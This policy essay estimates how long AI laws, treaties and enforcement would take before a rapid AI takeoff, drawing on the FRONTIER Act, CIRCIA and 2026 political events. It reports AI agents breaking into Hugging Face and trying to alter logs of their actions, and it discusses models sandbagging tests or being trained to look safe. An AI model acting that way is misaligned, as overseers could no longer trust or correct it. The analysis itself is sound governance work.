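The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is the usual example of a fast and successful treaty. Formal negotiations on the protocol began in December 1986, governments signed it on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989. But UN-sponsored talks on the ozone layer had begun in 1982, and had already produced a general convention in 1985 that required no specific cuts. Chemists had published the original warning in 1974. So the protocol took nine months to agree if counted from the start of formal negotiations, five and a half years from the first UN talks, or 13 years from the warning.

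Some researchers want to use the same two steps for AI. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for a framework convention, in which governments first agree on broad commitments and fill in the details through later protocols. The ozone case suggests that having a convention in place can make a protocol quick to agree on, but governments have to adopt the convention years in advance.

Nuclear agreements show how much time inspections can add. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958 but couldn't agree on how to check for underground tests. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they settled a treaty in ten days by leaving underground tests out. The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles included inspections on each other's territory. It took six years to negotiate, from November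 1981 to December 1987, and for more than a year the two sides weren't talking. In an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development, each country would need some way to check what the other is training, so the missile treaty is probably the better guide to how long it would take.

Talks can also last for many years. Governments agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN, and 13 years later there is still no treaty, partly because they disagree about whether the rules should be binding.

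The best-known estimate for an AI agreement comes from Oliver Guest's *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023). Guest considered a deal between the United States, its allies and China to oversee large training runs, partly through chips that can record them. Guest forecast that governments could negotiate it in about four years from a "risk awareness moment", after which the relevant people are so concerned that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. Guest also gave a 70% chance that the agreement would come into legal force within six months of being reached.

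The four-year figure is Guest's judgment, based on research into this one type of agreement, since there were no earlier AI agreements of the kind to count. Another forecaster first guessed one to two years, reasoning that frightened governments would hurry, but adopted Guest's figure because Guest had studied the question more deeply. The nuclear record makes four years look reasonable and perhaps slightly quick. The six months are harder to judge. The missile treaty came into force just under six months after it was signed, and the test ban after about two months, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, took more than four years because it needed many more countries to ratify it.

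Some of the researchers Scholefield and colleagues review think a treaty is unachievable in the near future because the United States, China and the EU compete and have very different policies. They would rather strengthen voluntary standards and existing institutions. A US president can also avoid the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs by making a political commitment instead, as President Obama did with Iran in 2015. But the next president can abandon that commitment, as President Trump did in 2018.

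### The range, and what is missing from it

The middle column in the table of cases is a rough judgment, because none of these routes has enough AI laws for a reliable average. For executive action, the time runs from the event that prompted the action.

| Route | Low | Typical | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive action | 3 days | 2 months | 11 months |
| US federal statute | 8 days | 14 to 22 months | More than one two-year Congress |
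| US state statute | 9 months | 13 months | 20 months |
| EU law | 8 months | 2 to 3 years | 4 years and 3 months |
| International agreement | 9 months | 4 to 6 years | More than 13 years |

The 18 months used in the earlier worked examples is in the middle of the range for an ordinary federal statute. Plan A looks more ambitious, because in that scenario a new president takes office in January 2029 and reaches an agreement with China the same year. That would match the pace of the final nine months of negotiations on the Montreal Protocol, but without the five years of talks that came before them.

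The table is too optimistic because almost everything in it eventually passed, while Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce. SB 1047 never became law, so it appears here only as the slow start of SB 53. The table probably leaves out strict bills more often than others, since the strictest state bills were the ones that failed. Using "14 to 22 months" to forecast a strict limit on AI research therefore means relying on laws that were much easier to pass.

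A better forecast would separately estimate the chance that the bill passes and how long it takes if it does. The illustrative forecaster from earlier gave a 47.5% chance that a rule binding from July 2028 would precede takeoff. If the bill behind that rule has a 30% chance of passing in time to bind by then, the chance of having the rule before takeoff is about 14%. This calculation assumes the two events are independent. They may not be, because Congress might finally pass a strict bill out of alarm at a takeoff that has already begun.

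## From enactment to enforcement

Even a law that passes in time has no effect until someone can enforce it. An agency has to turn general wording into definitions that a company's lawyers can apply. It then needs staff or outside auditors with access to the company, a way to measure what they find, and penalties large enough to deter violations. The company can challenge much of this in court. The earlier examples allowed 15 months for all these steps, but a recent American law on a much less contentious subject will probably have taken almost five years.

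### A definition that took years

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law on 15 March 2022. It requires organisations such as hospitals and power companies to report serious hacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. According to the legal alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, Congress gave CISA two years to propose detailed rules and another 18 months to finish them, a total of three and a half years even without delays. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, then missed the autumn 2025 deadline for the final version. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that CISA also missed a September 2026 target and sent the rule to the White House budget office for review on 1 October.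 National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

Companies had objected that the proposal covered too many of them and defined an incident so broadly that CISA would be flooded with trivial reports. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) lists four criteria, any one of which makes an incident reportable, including "significant operational disruption". A hospital that loses its booking system for an afternoon after an attack can't tell from those words whether it has to report.

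In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) warns that the phrase "critical safety incident" could cause the same trouble in AI law. An AI regulator would at least have fewer companies to deal with. CISA estimated that its rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, and Khan counts roughly five leading AI developers. But while security specialists broadly know what a hack is, there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which Khan analyses, would require companies to evaluate both.

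### A test with a time limit

Under OpenAI's proposal, published in June 2026, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would eventually test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. If CAISI didn't finish testing in time, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the test binds companies only as far as CAISI's capacity allows.

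Suppose five companies each submit four models a year and CAISI can complete ten evaluations in that time. Half the models would be released untested. If automated research then doubled the number of new models, three-quarters would be released untested. A faster takeoff would therefore weaken testing unless CAISI's capacity grew just as quickly.

A bill in Congress has the same weakness, though it is otherwise stricter. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act of November 2026 would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. Companies would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but they could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

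Khan suggests changing what happens after a missed deadline, such as by giving the tester a limited extension. More money would also help, though perhaps less than expected. An early House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks computing power for tests is fairly cheap, and that the harder problems are getting secure facilities and hiring experts whom AI companies pay far more. Special hiring powers would speed up recruitment but wouldn't close the pay gap.

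Neither test would cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. OpenAI proposes separate, periodic assessments of such models by certified outside assessors. Khan points out that hardly any such assessors exist.

### Four ways to slow the companies down

The AI Futures Project proposed four domestic options in August 2026, mostly built around things an inspector can count. Each needs more preparation than the last, and the group would introduce them roughly in order, choosing between the second and third.

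Under a temporary pause, companies would stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones. The government could require them to use their computing power only to run finished models for outside customers (inference) and to leave spare chips idle. An inspector would then only have to check whether a chip was serving a customer. If the penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient, though the group would prefer auditors inside the companies.

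During a pause, companies could stockpile AI-generated training data to use when it ends, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. A pause would also stop most safety research that needs a lot of computing power, which is one reason the group treats a pause as a stopgap. Governments could already test the verification process by asking auditors to check how much computing power goes to customers, without yet requiring a minimum amount.

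**Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making their models more capable. Much AI research improves both safety and capabilities, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. Requiring publication avoids that judgment, because a company that used the 25% to find a cheaper way of training models would pay for the work and then have to share the result with its competitors.

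Auditors with the access of a privileged employee would check the shares. They would have to examine the customers closely, since a company could sell access to a contractor that uses the model to generate training data and then sells the data back. The group would ban companies from buying such data or training on their customers' conversations. Regulators would also measure how quickly models were improving and adjust the shares accordingly. This would give companies a reason to make their models do badly on tests. Auditors could try to detect this by training a model further on research tasks and seeing whether hidden skills appear.

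Publication could also make the safety research less useful, because a company that doesn't want to reveal its best code might run its safety experiments on older code. The group would therefore pilot the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Before raising the share, it would work out which details companies may withhold. AI systems could do some of the auditing, and auditors could erase the systems' memories afterwards to protect trade secrets.

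Under an age limit on research models, companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. A model finished in January could start helping in October. Auditors would need a training date for every model and a record of what each one was doing.

The dates are easier to check than whether a model was used for AI research. Fixing a bug in training software probably counts as AI research, while fixing one in the billing system doesn't, and an engineer might ask a model for both within an hour. If safety work were exempt, companies could label other research as safety work. They could also keep updating an old model and claim that it was still the same one, so the rule would need to define when training ends. A company could pilot the system now by logging which model it used for each research task.

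People who doubt that takeoff will be fast have less reason to oppose this option, because the rule costs companies little if models improve little in nine months.

Under a ceiling on assessed risk, independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and might forbid any company to exceed 1% a month. A company could stay under the ceiling by slowing down, using safer methods or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

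The group's example assumes three leading companies. If each ran a 1% risk of a takeover every month, the total chance over 18 months would be about 42%, close to the 40% that the group thinks good rules could achieve. But good rules would probably also make takeoff longer, and over 30 months a 1% monthly ceiling for each company would allow a 60% chance. Keeping the total at 40% for that long would require a ceiling of a little under 0.6%. The regulator would have to revise the ceiling whenever its forecast of takeoff changed.

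It would also have to trust the number. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but engineers have a great many flights and failed parts to learn from, while AI assessors have no past takeovers to study. METR's Frontier Risk Report, one of the closest existing models for such an assessment, contains no numerical estimates of risk. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Either kind of bias would be hard to prove, whereas an auditor can show that a company used 60% of its chips for customers instead of 70%. In the meantime, companies could give assessors more information, such as details of safety incidents and whether they had trained their models to look safer than they are.

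### How much set-up a pause needs

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". This seems right about checking compliance with a short pause. There are few companies to watch, many employees would know about a forbidden training run, and a large run can take months, so cheating for a few weeks would gain little. A year-long pause would be harder to police because companies would have more to gain from cheating and more time to do it. The government would probably need auditors inside the companies.

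Legal authority is a bigger obstacle. The group acknowledges that some of its proposals may require approval from Congress. A new agency with the power to compel audits might also require it, and presidents have no clear power of their own to order a pause. A pause could start the day after Congress authorised it, but passing the law could still take a year or more. Congress could shorten the wait by granting the authority in advance.

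An international pause needs stronger checks because each government would have to verify what happens in places where it has no police or courts. The United States can subpoena an American company's staff and fine or imprison its executives, but it can't do that in China. A company is also unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centre to fool an auditor, but a government might, and it could alter the equipment before installation. The group therefore thinks software checks might be enough at home, while an international agreement would need hardware such as network taps, which monitor traffic between chips. Both sides would also have to look for secret data centres and agree on who does the inspections.

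With that hardware, countries could modify data centres to run finished models but not train new ones, so customers could keep using AI. Otherwise, each country might have to switch off most of its advanced chips. Preparation therefore makes an international pause much less disruptive, which probably makes governments more willing to agree to one. Preparation matters much less for a short domestic pause.

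### What the FRONTIER Act would put in place

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the government part of the missing authority. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would cover any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and would add duties for bigger companies.

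A large developer, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An outside auditor would check every year whether it had done so. Developers with $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue would also need a licensed assessor, known as an independent verification organisation. The assessor would judge whether the plan was good enough, report at least every six months, and cover models used only inside the company.

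The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. These parts would start working at very different times. The estimates in the last column are rough.

| Part of the bill | Timing in the bill | Likely first effect after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders | Available at once | Days, if the Secretary has evidence |
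| Reports on newly released models | Due with each release | Weeks |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Reporting channel due within 6 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Published plans and yearly audits | Due within 12 months | 12 to 18 months |
| Licensed assessors | Due within 12 months of the first suitable licence | 27 to 42 months |

Emergency orders would come first because they need no new regulations and take effect when the company receives them. The Secretary could issue a provisional order without warning if the danger left no time to give one. That order would last up to 45 days, and a final order another 90, so the Secretary could stop a model for about four and a half months before having to justify a renewal. Courts could hear only constitutional objections to a provisional order until a final order followed, and suing wouldn't automatically suspend the final order. Breaking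 an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison.

The emergency power would be available almost immediately, but the Secretary would still need to know that something was wrong. The bill requires a licensed assessor to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, though there may be no licensed assessors for two years or more. Until then, the Secretary would depend on whistleblowers, voluntary testing and the companies' own reports. The emergency power would probably work much better once assessor licensing, the slowest part of the bill, was running.

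The bill also fits takeoff poorly. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through causes such as a cyberattack or a model evading control. A company's very rapid automation of its research might not meet that definition until the danger was obvious. Each order would also have to name a particular developer and model, so the Secretary couldn't use one order to slow the whole industry. The bill contains none of the AI Futures Project's four options.

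The yearly audits should start fairly promptly, because the July bill lets companies hire any competent independent auditor to check whether they followed their plans. The June draft, summarised in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would have required CAISI to license those auditors first. The July bill also lists what the plans must cover, so companies would have to publish them even if the detailed regulations came late. The 15 months in the earlier worked examples is a reasonable estimate for this part.

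The time allowed between enactment and enforcement is too short for the licensed assessors. The Commerce Department would have six months to write the licensing rules. If the first licence took another three months, companies could wait a further year to hire an assessor, who might take six months to report. That adds up to 27 months, or 42 if the rules ran 15 months late, roughly as CIRCIA's will have done. The bill sets no final date, so if nobody qualified for a licence, the duty to hire an assessor would never begin. A single assessor with room for one client would start the one-year hiring period for every company, which could lead to a queue. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece, sensibly suggests publishing waiting times.

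Khan argues that with only about five developers to assess, government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent. But they would need a budget, and the bill provides only a fee to cover the cost of registration.

Even a good assessor might not change much. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an assessor who expected a model to add hundreds of billions of dollars to the economy could accept a substantial chance of a $1 billion disaster. The bill would fine a company for failing to respond to an assessor's recommendations, but doesn't clearly fine it for rejecting them. Later regulations might make some of them compulsory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports licensed assessors, wants the government to have more power to act before a catastrophe is imminent. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits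 That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly says that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools.

The ordinary fines are also modest. A company big enough to need a licensed assessor spends at least $9 million a day on AI, so a fine of $1 million a day for each violation would add at most 11% to that. A company that expected to gain several months on its rivals might pay it. The $10 million fine for defying an emergency order would more than double the spending of a company at that threshold.

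The bill could reduce enforcement at first, because it would stop states from enforcing their own rules on catastrophic-risk plans, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws affected. The block on state enforcement has no delayed start, so companies could go up to a year without having to publish a safety plan under state or federal law.

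This may change, because Trahan is reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. He had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

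### What a deadline takes for granted

All these estimates assume that only a few companies can build dangerous models, which will become less true as algorithms improve. The FRONTIER Act lets regulators raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. The Act is meant to cover research that companies keep private, but it leaves a serious gap. A company could spend billions of dollars on research and avoid the duties for large developers because its revenue was too low. If it never released a model, it wouldn't have to publish a report on one either.

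Limits on computing power also depend on the regulator finding all of it. Suppose a company declares a million chips and uses 5% of them, or 50,000, to improve its models. If it secretly rents another 100,000 for the same work, it triples the computing power it uses for research while its records still show 5%. Governments already struggle to track who is using which chips. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the Commerce Department was still addressing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

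Auditors need records as well as access. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen. The FRONTIER Act makes companies keep their audit reports for years but doesn't specify what they must log while training a model or using it for research. An auditor who arrives in December may not be able to tell which model wrote the training code in June. Even an honest company's logs could be wrong if AI agents alter them, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to do with the records of their actions.

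US rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to later models trained largely on a suspended model's outputs, but it would bind only the named company, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly worked with that company. It would not stop a Chinese company that had copied the model independently. The United States could restrict the Chinese company's supply of chips or its sales to Americans, but couldn't send an auditor into its data centre. If a rule works only when Chinese companies follow it too, the deadline has to leave time to negotiate with China as well as to pass and enforce a US law.

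## When governments respond to alarm

A legislature can have a finished bill and three years to pass it and still not vote. People who count back from a takeoff date often assume that a shock, perhaps an accident that frightens everyone at once, will create the political will to act. To meet the deadline, the shock would have to come early enough, and the people it frightens would have to support the right law. Several shocks occurred in 2026, so the year is a fair first test of that assumption.

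### What has to happen besides alarm

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people working on American health and transport policy to find out why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three "streams" that run mostly separately: problems that worry officials, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and who holds office. Suppose a bridge collapses, and engineers had worked out an inspection scheme ten years earlier. The scheme will probably still not be adopted unless the governor at the time wants to spend money on bridges. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens, and someone who has been promoting the scheme can get it adopted. The window may close within weeks because news coverage shifts to other subjects, an attempt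 fails, or officials feel they have already dealt with the matter.

Counting back from takeoff gives an estimate of when the regulatory window shuts, after which a law would come too late to help. It gives no reason to think that a policy window, Kingdon's term for a period when a law can pass, will open before then.

Oliver Guest's four-year estimate for an AI treaty starts from a "risk awareness moment", when concern among the people who matter reaches a threshold. This covers Kingdon's problem stream and part of the politics stream, but somebody still has to have a proposal ready. It is also unclear whose concern counts. One forecaster who built on Guest's work looked only at officials and technical experts, because researchers disagree about how much the public influences policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in 2014, across 1,779 policy questions, that average citizens' preferences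 had almost no independent effect on what the US government did. Researchers who later reanalyzed the same data disputed this.

Alarm could even weaken regulation. A government that pays little attention to AI might still restrict it over jobs or electricity bills. A government that starts to believe AI will decide which country dominates the world has a strong reason to build it first, and may drop those restrictions. Slowing down looks like self-defence only if the government also concludes that the AI itself is the threat, whoever builds it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) takes the second view, accepting that superintelligence could be catastrophic but arguing that America must build it before China does. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union both understood in 1946 what nuclear weapons could do, but failed to agree on the Baruch Plan for international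 control.

How a government responds to an accident depends on what people blame for it. If an AI system shuts down a power grid and the public blames Chinese hackers, the government will probably put more money into American AI.

### July: a break-in and a letter

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the draft behind the FRONTIER Act on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI told the public what its agents had done to Hugging Face. The executive branch had also taken its most forceful step of the year before that disclosure, imposing export controls on two Anthropic models. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of June, less than three weeks after imposing them (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

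The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and admitted responsibility on 21 July.

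The first bills came within two days of OpenAI's announcement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill on testing models before deployment on the day of the announcement. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down their most powerful systems, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Given how little time had passed, the sponsors probably had most of the text already, as Kingdon would expect, and the intrusion made others more willing to listen.

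On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. When Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day, it had 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. By one rough count, the signers included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signers wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

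In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models. An executive order from June had already set a deadline of 1 August, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*. The review was therefore due regardless of the letter or the break-in, and it didn't address the letter's request for pacing tools.

### September: a resignation and a request to slow down

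Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the Republican leader of the Senate, John Thune, spoke that night to the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar about legislation they were working on. They were starting from a bill they had first introduced in 2023.

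The people who controlled the agenda were less receptive. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning on 13 September that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China. President Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In other posts and remarks, he called talk of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy".

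Johnson also said that the companies could slow themselves down without the government making them, according to WQCS's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. That overlooks the intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which the July letter had said each company and country was under. The signers had gone to the government because of that pressure.

These replies only partly fit the worry about racing. Trump clearly thinks AI is enormously important, and later that month he called it bigger than the industrial revolution and promised never to stifle it. But he and Johnson were defending a race already under way, and there is no sign that the warnings made either of them want to go faster.

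On 16 September the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to pass a kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's objection that the requirement was so broad it might apply to search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study would take more time. The episode is weak evidence about how much support the bill had, since it would have failed even with 99 senators in favour.

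Kennedy had chosen the shortcut because he saw no other way. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterm elections and probably also in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the elections and the new Congress. The House returned on 14 September for only four working days before its members left to campaign until November. Don Beyer, a Democrat who helps lead the congressional AI caucus, thought several bills had enough votes to pass and blamed the leadership. No AI safety bill reached the House floor, so nobody could check whether the votes were there.

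### A voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies met at the White House, and six signed an accord: Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

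Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. It also doesn't call for a slowdown, which Amodei had wanted. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law, so a later bill could start from something the companies have already signed.

An accord like this can also make legislation less likely. Johnson had wanted the President to meet the companies instead of having Congress pass an emergency law, and that meeting had now taken place. Kingdon's policy windows often close when officials feel they have done something about the problem.

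OpenAI did take a costly step that week. On 28 September it announced that it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because the model hadn't met safety standards in internal tests, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports. A company can make or reverse such a decision in a day.

### The elections and after

By late October, AI executives had become a political liability in Washington, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November.

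It is hard to say how much of that was about AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so the 56% may include people who are angry about their electricity bills but have no opinion on recursive self-improvement. Rob Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing. On 9 November more than two-thirds of the Senate voted (73 to 25) to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from data centres' power costs, which is a different problem from recursive self-improvement.

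Members of both parties also pushed to put tighter chip export controls into the year-end defence bill after Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. This is closer to what people worried about racing would expect, because a scandal about China quickly led to proposals against it. Wiblin would welcome such controls anyway, since he thinks they would strengthen the American position in any later treaty talks.

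In new proposals on 30 November, Amodei called for a federal law that would include a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one, and Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) sums up the 11 weeks since Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear agreement in Congress on what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws.

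### How long each response took

The table measures time from the day each alarm became public. For the break-in, that is the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, at least eight days after the agents finished.

| Alarm | First known talks or statement in Washington | Next bill, or attempt to pass one | White House accord | Binding federal law by 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, 21 July | Same day | Same day | 70 days | None after 136 days |
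| Employees' letter, 28 July | Same week, at meetings Altman had planned | 37 days | 63 days | None after 129 days |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | 4 days | 1 day | 21 days | None after 87 days |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Same day | 4 days | 17 days | None after 83 days |

The figures measure only the time between an alarm and a later political action, and some make the alarm look more influential than it was. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act a day after Coxon resigned. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that they cited the break-in as their reason, so the bill is better counted as a response to the break-in 50 days earlier. The 37-day interval after the letter ends with a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, which goes far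 beyond what the signers requested. The alarms also built on one another, so the accord can't be counted as a separate response to each of the four.

Still, the columns differ widely. Talk and bills took anything from hours to seven weeks, a voluntary agreement took up to ten weeks, and there is still no binding law. An estimate of lawmaking time based on how quickly politicians react to the news would therefore be much too short.

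### The votes a bill would need

The new Congress sits from January 2027. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate.

An ordinary bill passes the House with 218 votes. In the Senate, opponents can keep debate going indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 senators vote to end it. If the President vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each house vote for it again. The table assumes every member votes.

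| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning over four Republican senators seems achievable, since Kennedy, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have all pushed for action on AI. Winning over eleven would be harder, because that is a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate, and they would have to vote against a president of their own party. The House is slightly easier, since the 31 Republicans needed there are less than a fifth of the party's members.

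The assumption that every Democrat agrees is also generous. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, while others prefer safety reviews or incident reports. For each Democrat who opposes a bill as too strict or too weak, an override needs one more Republican vote. A stricter bill will probably lose votes in both parties, so the rules that would slow a takeoff most are the least likely to survive a veto.

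A bill also faces obstacles before any vote. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Without such a committee, a broad bill may have to pass through many others, because AI affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. Saxena reports that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if it had remained a single bill.

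### Working around a veto

Wiblin proposes four things that the new Congress could do even with a hostile president.

Congress could start with measures that both parties already like. Wiblin thinks some of these might win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate, enough to survive a veto. His examples are stronger export controls on chips and a requirement that companies protect their models from theft. He is less sure about protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports and kill switches. Better security is worth having early, but none of these measures would slow a takeoff.

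Congress could also attach AI provisions to must-pass bills, such as the annual defence bill or the bills that fund the government. A president who vetoed one would risk leaving the armed forces without a budget or closing government offices. Wiblin would first try adding money for CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models.

Attaching AI provisions to must-pass bills has had mixed results. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes how Congress put provisions on military and intelligence use of AI into the defence act for 2026. But Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) reports that supporters of overriding state AI laws failed to get such a provision into either the defence act or the 2025 budget law, though the President wanted it. Narrow provisions seem to pass more easily this way than contested ones. The President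 can also veto a must-pass bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him nine days later, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, because members wanted the rest of the bill.

The legislative calendar could also delay regulation. The annual defence bill usually becomes law in December, so the new Congress may have to wait until December 2027 to pass a rule through it. If the rule then took 15 months to implement, it would take effect in March 2029. The illustrative forecaster from earlier, who gives takeoff a 40% chance of beginning in 2027, would put the chance that this happens before takeoff at about 33%. Money for a testing body could help sooner because it doesn't need a new rule.

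The Senate can also refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it dislikes, which Wiblin considers the least important of his four routes.

Hearings look more useful. A committee can call company staff to testify under oath without 60 votes or the President's signature, so it could begin in January. Wiblin would ask what models the companies are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results. Outsiders trying to judge how far research automation has gone lack this information. The answers might also persuade some of the missing Republicans.

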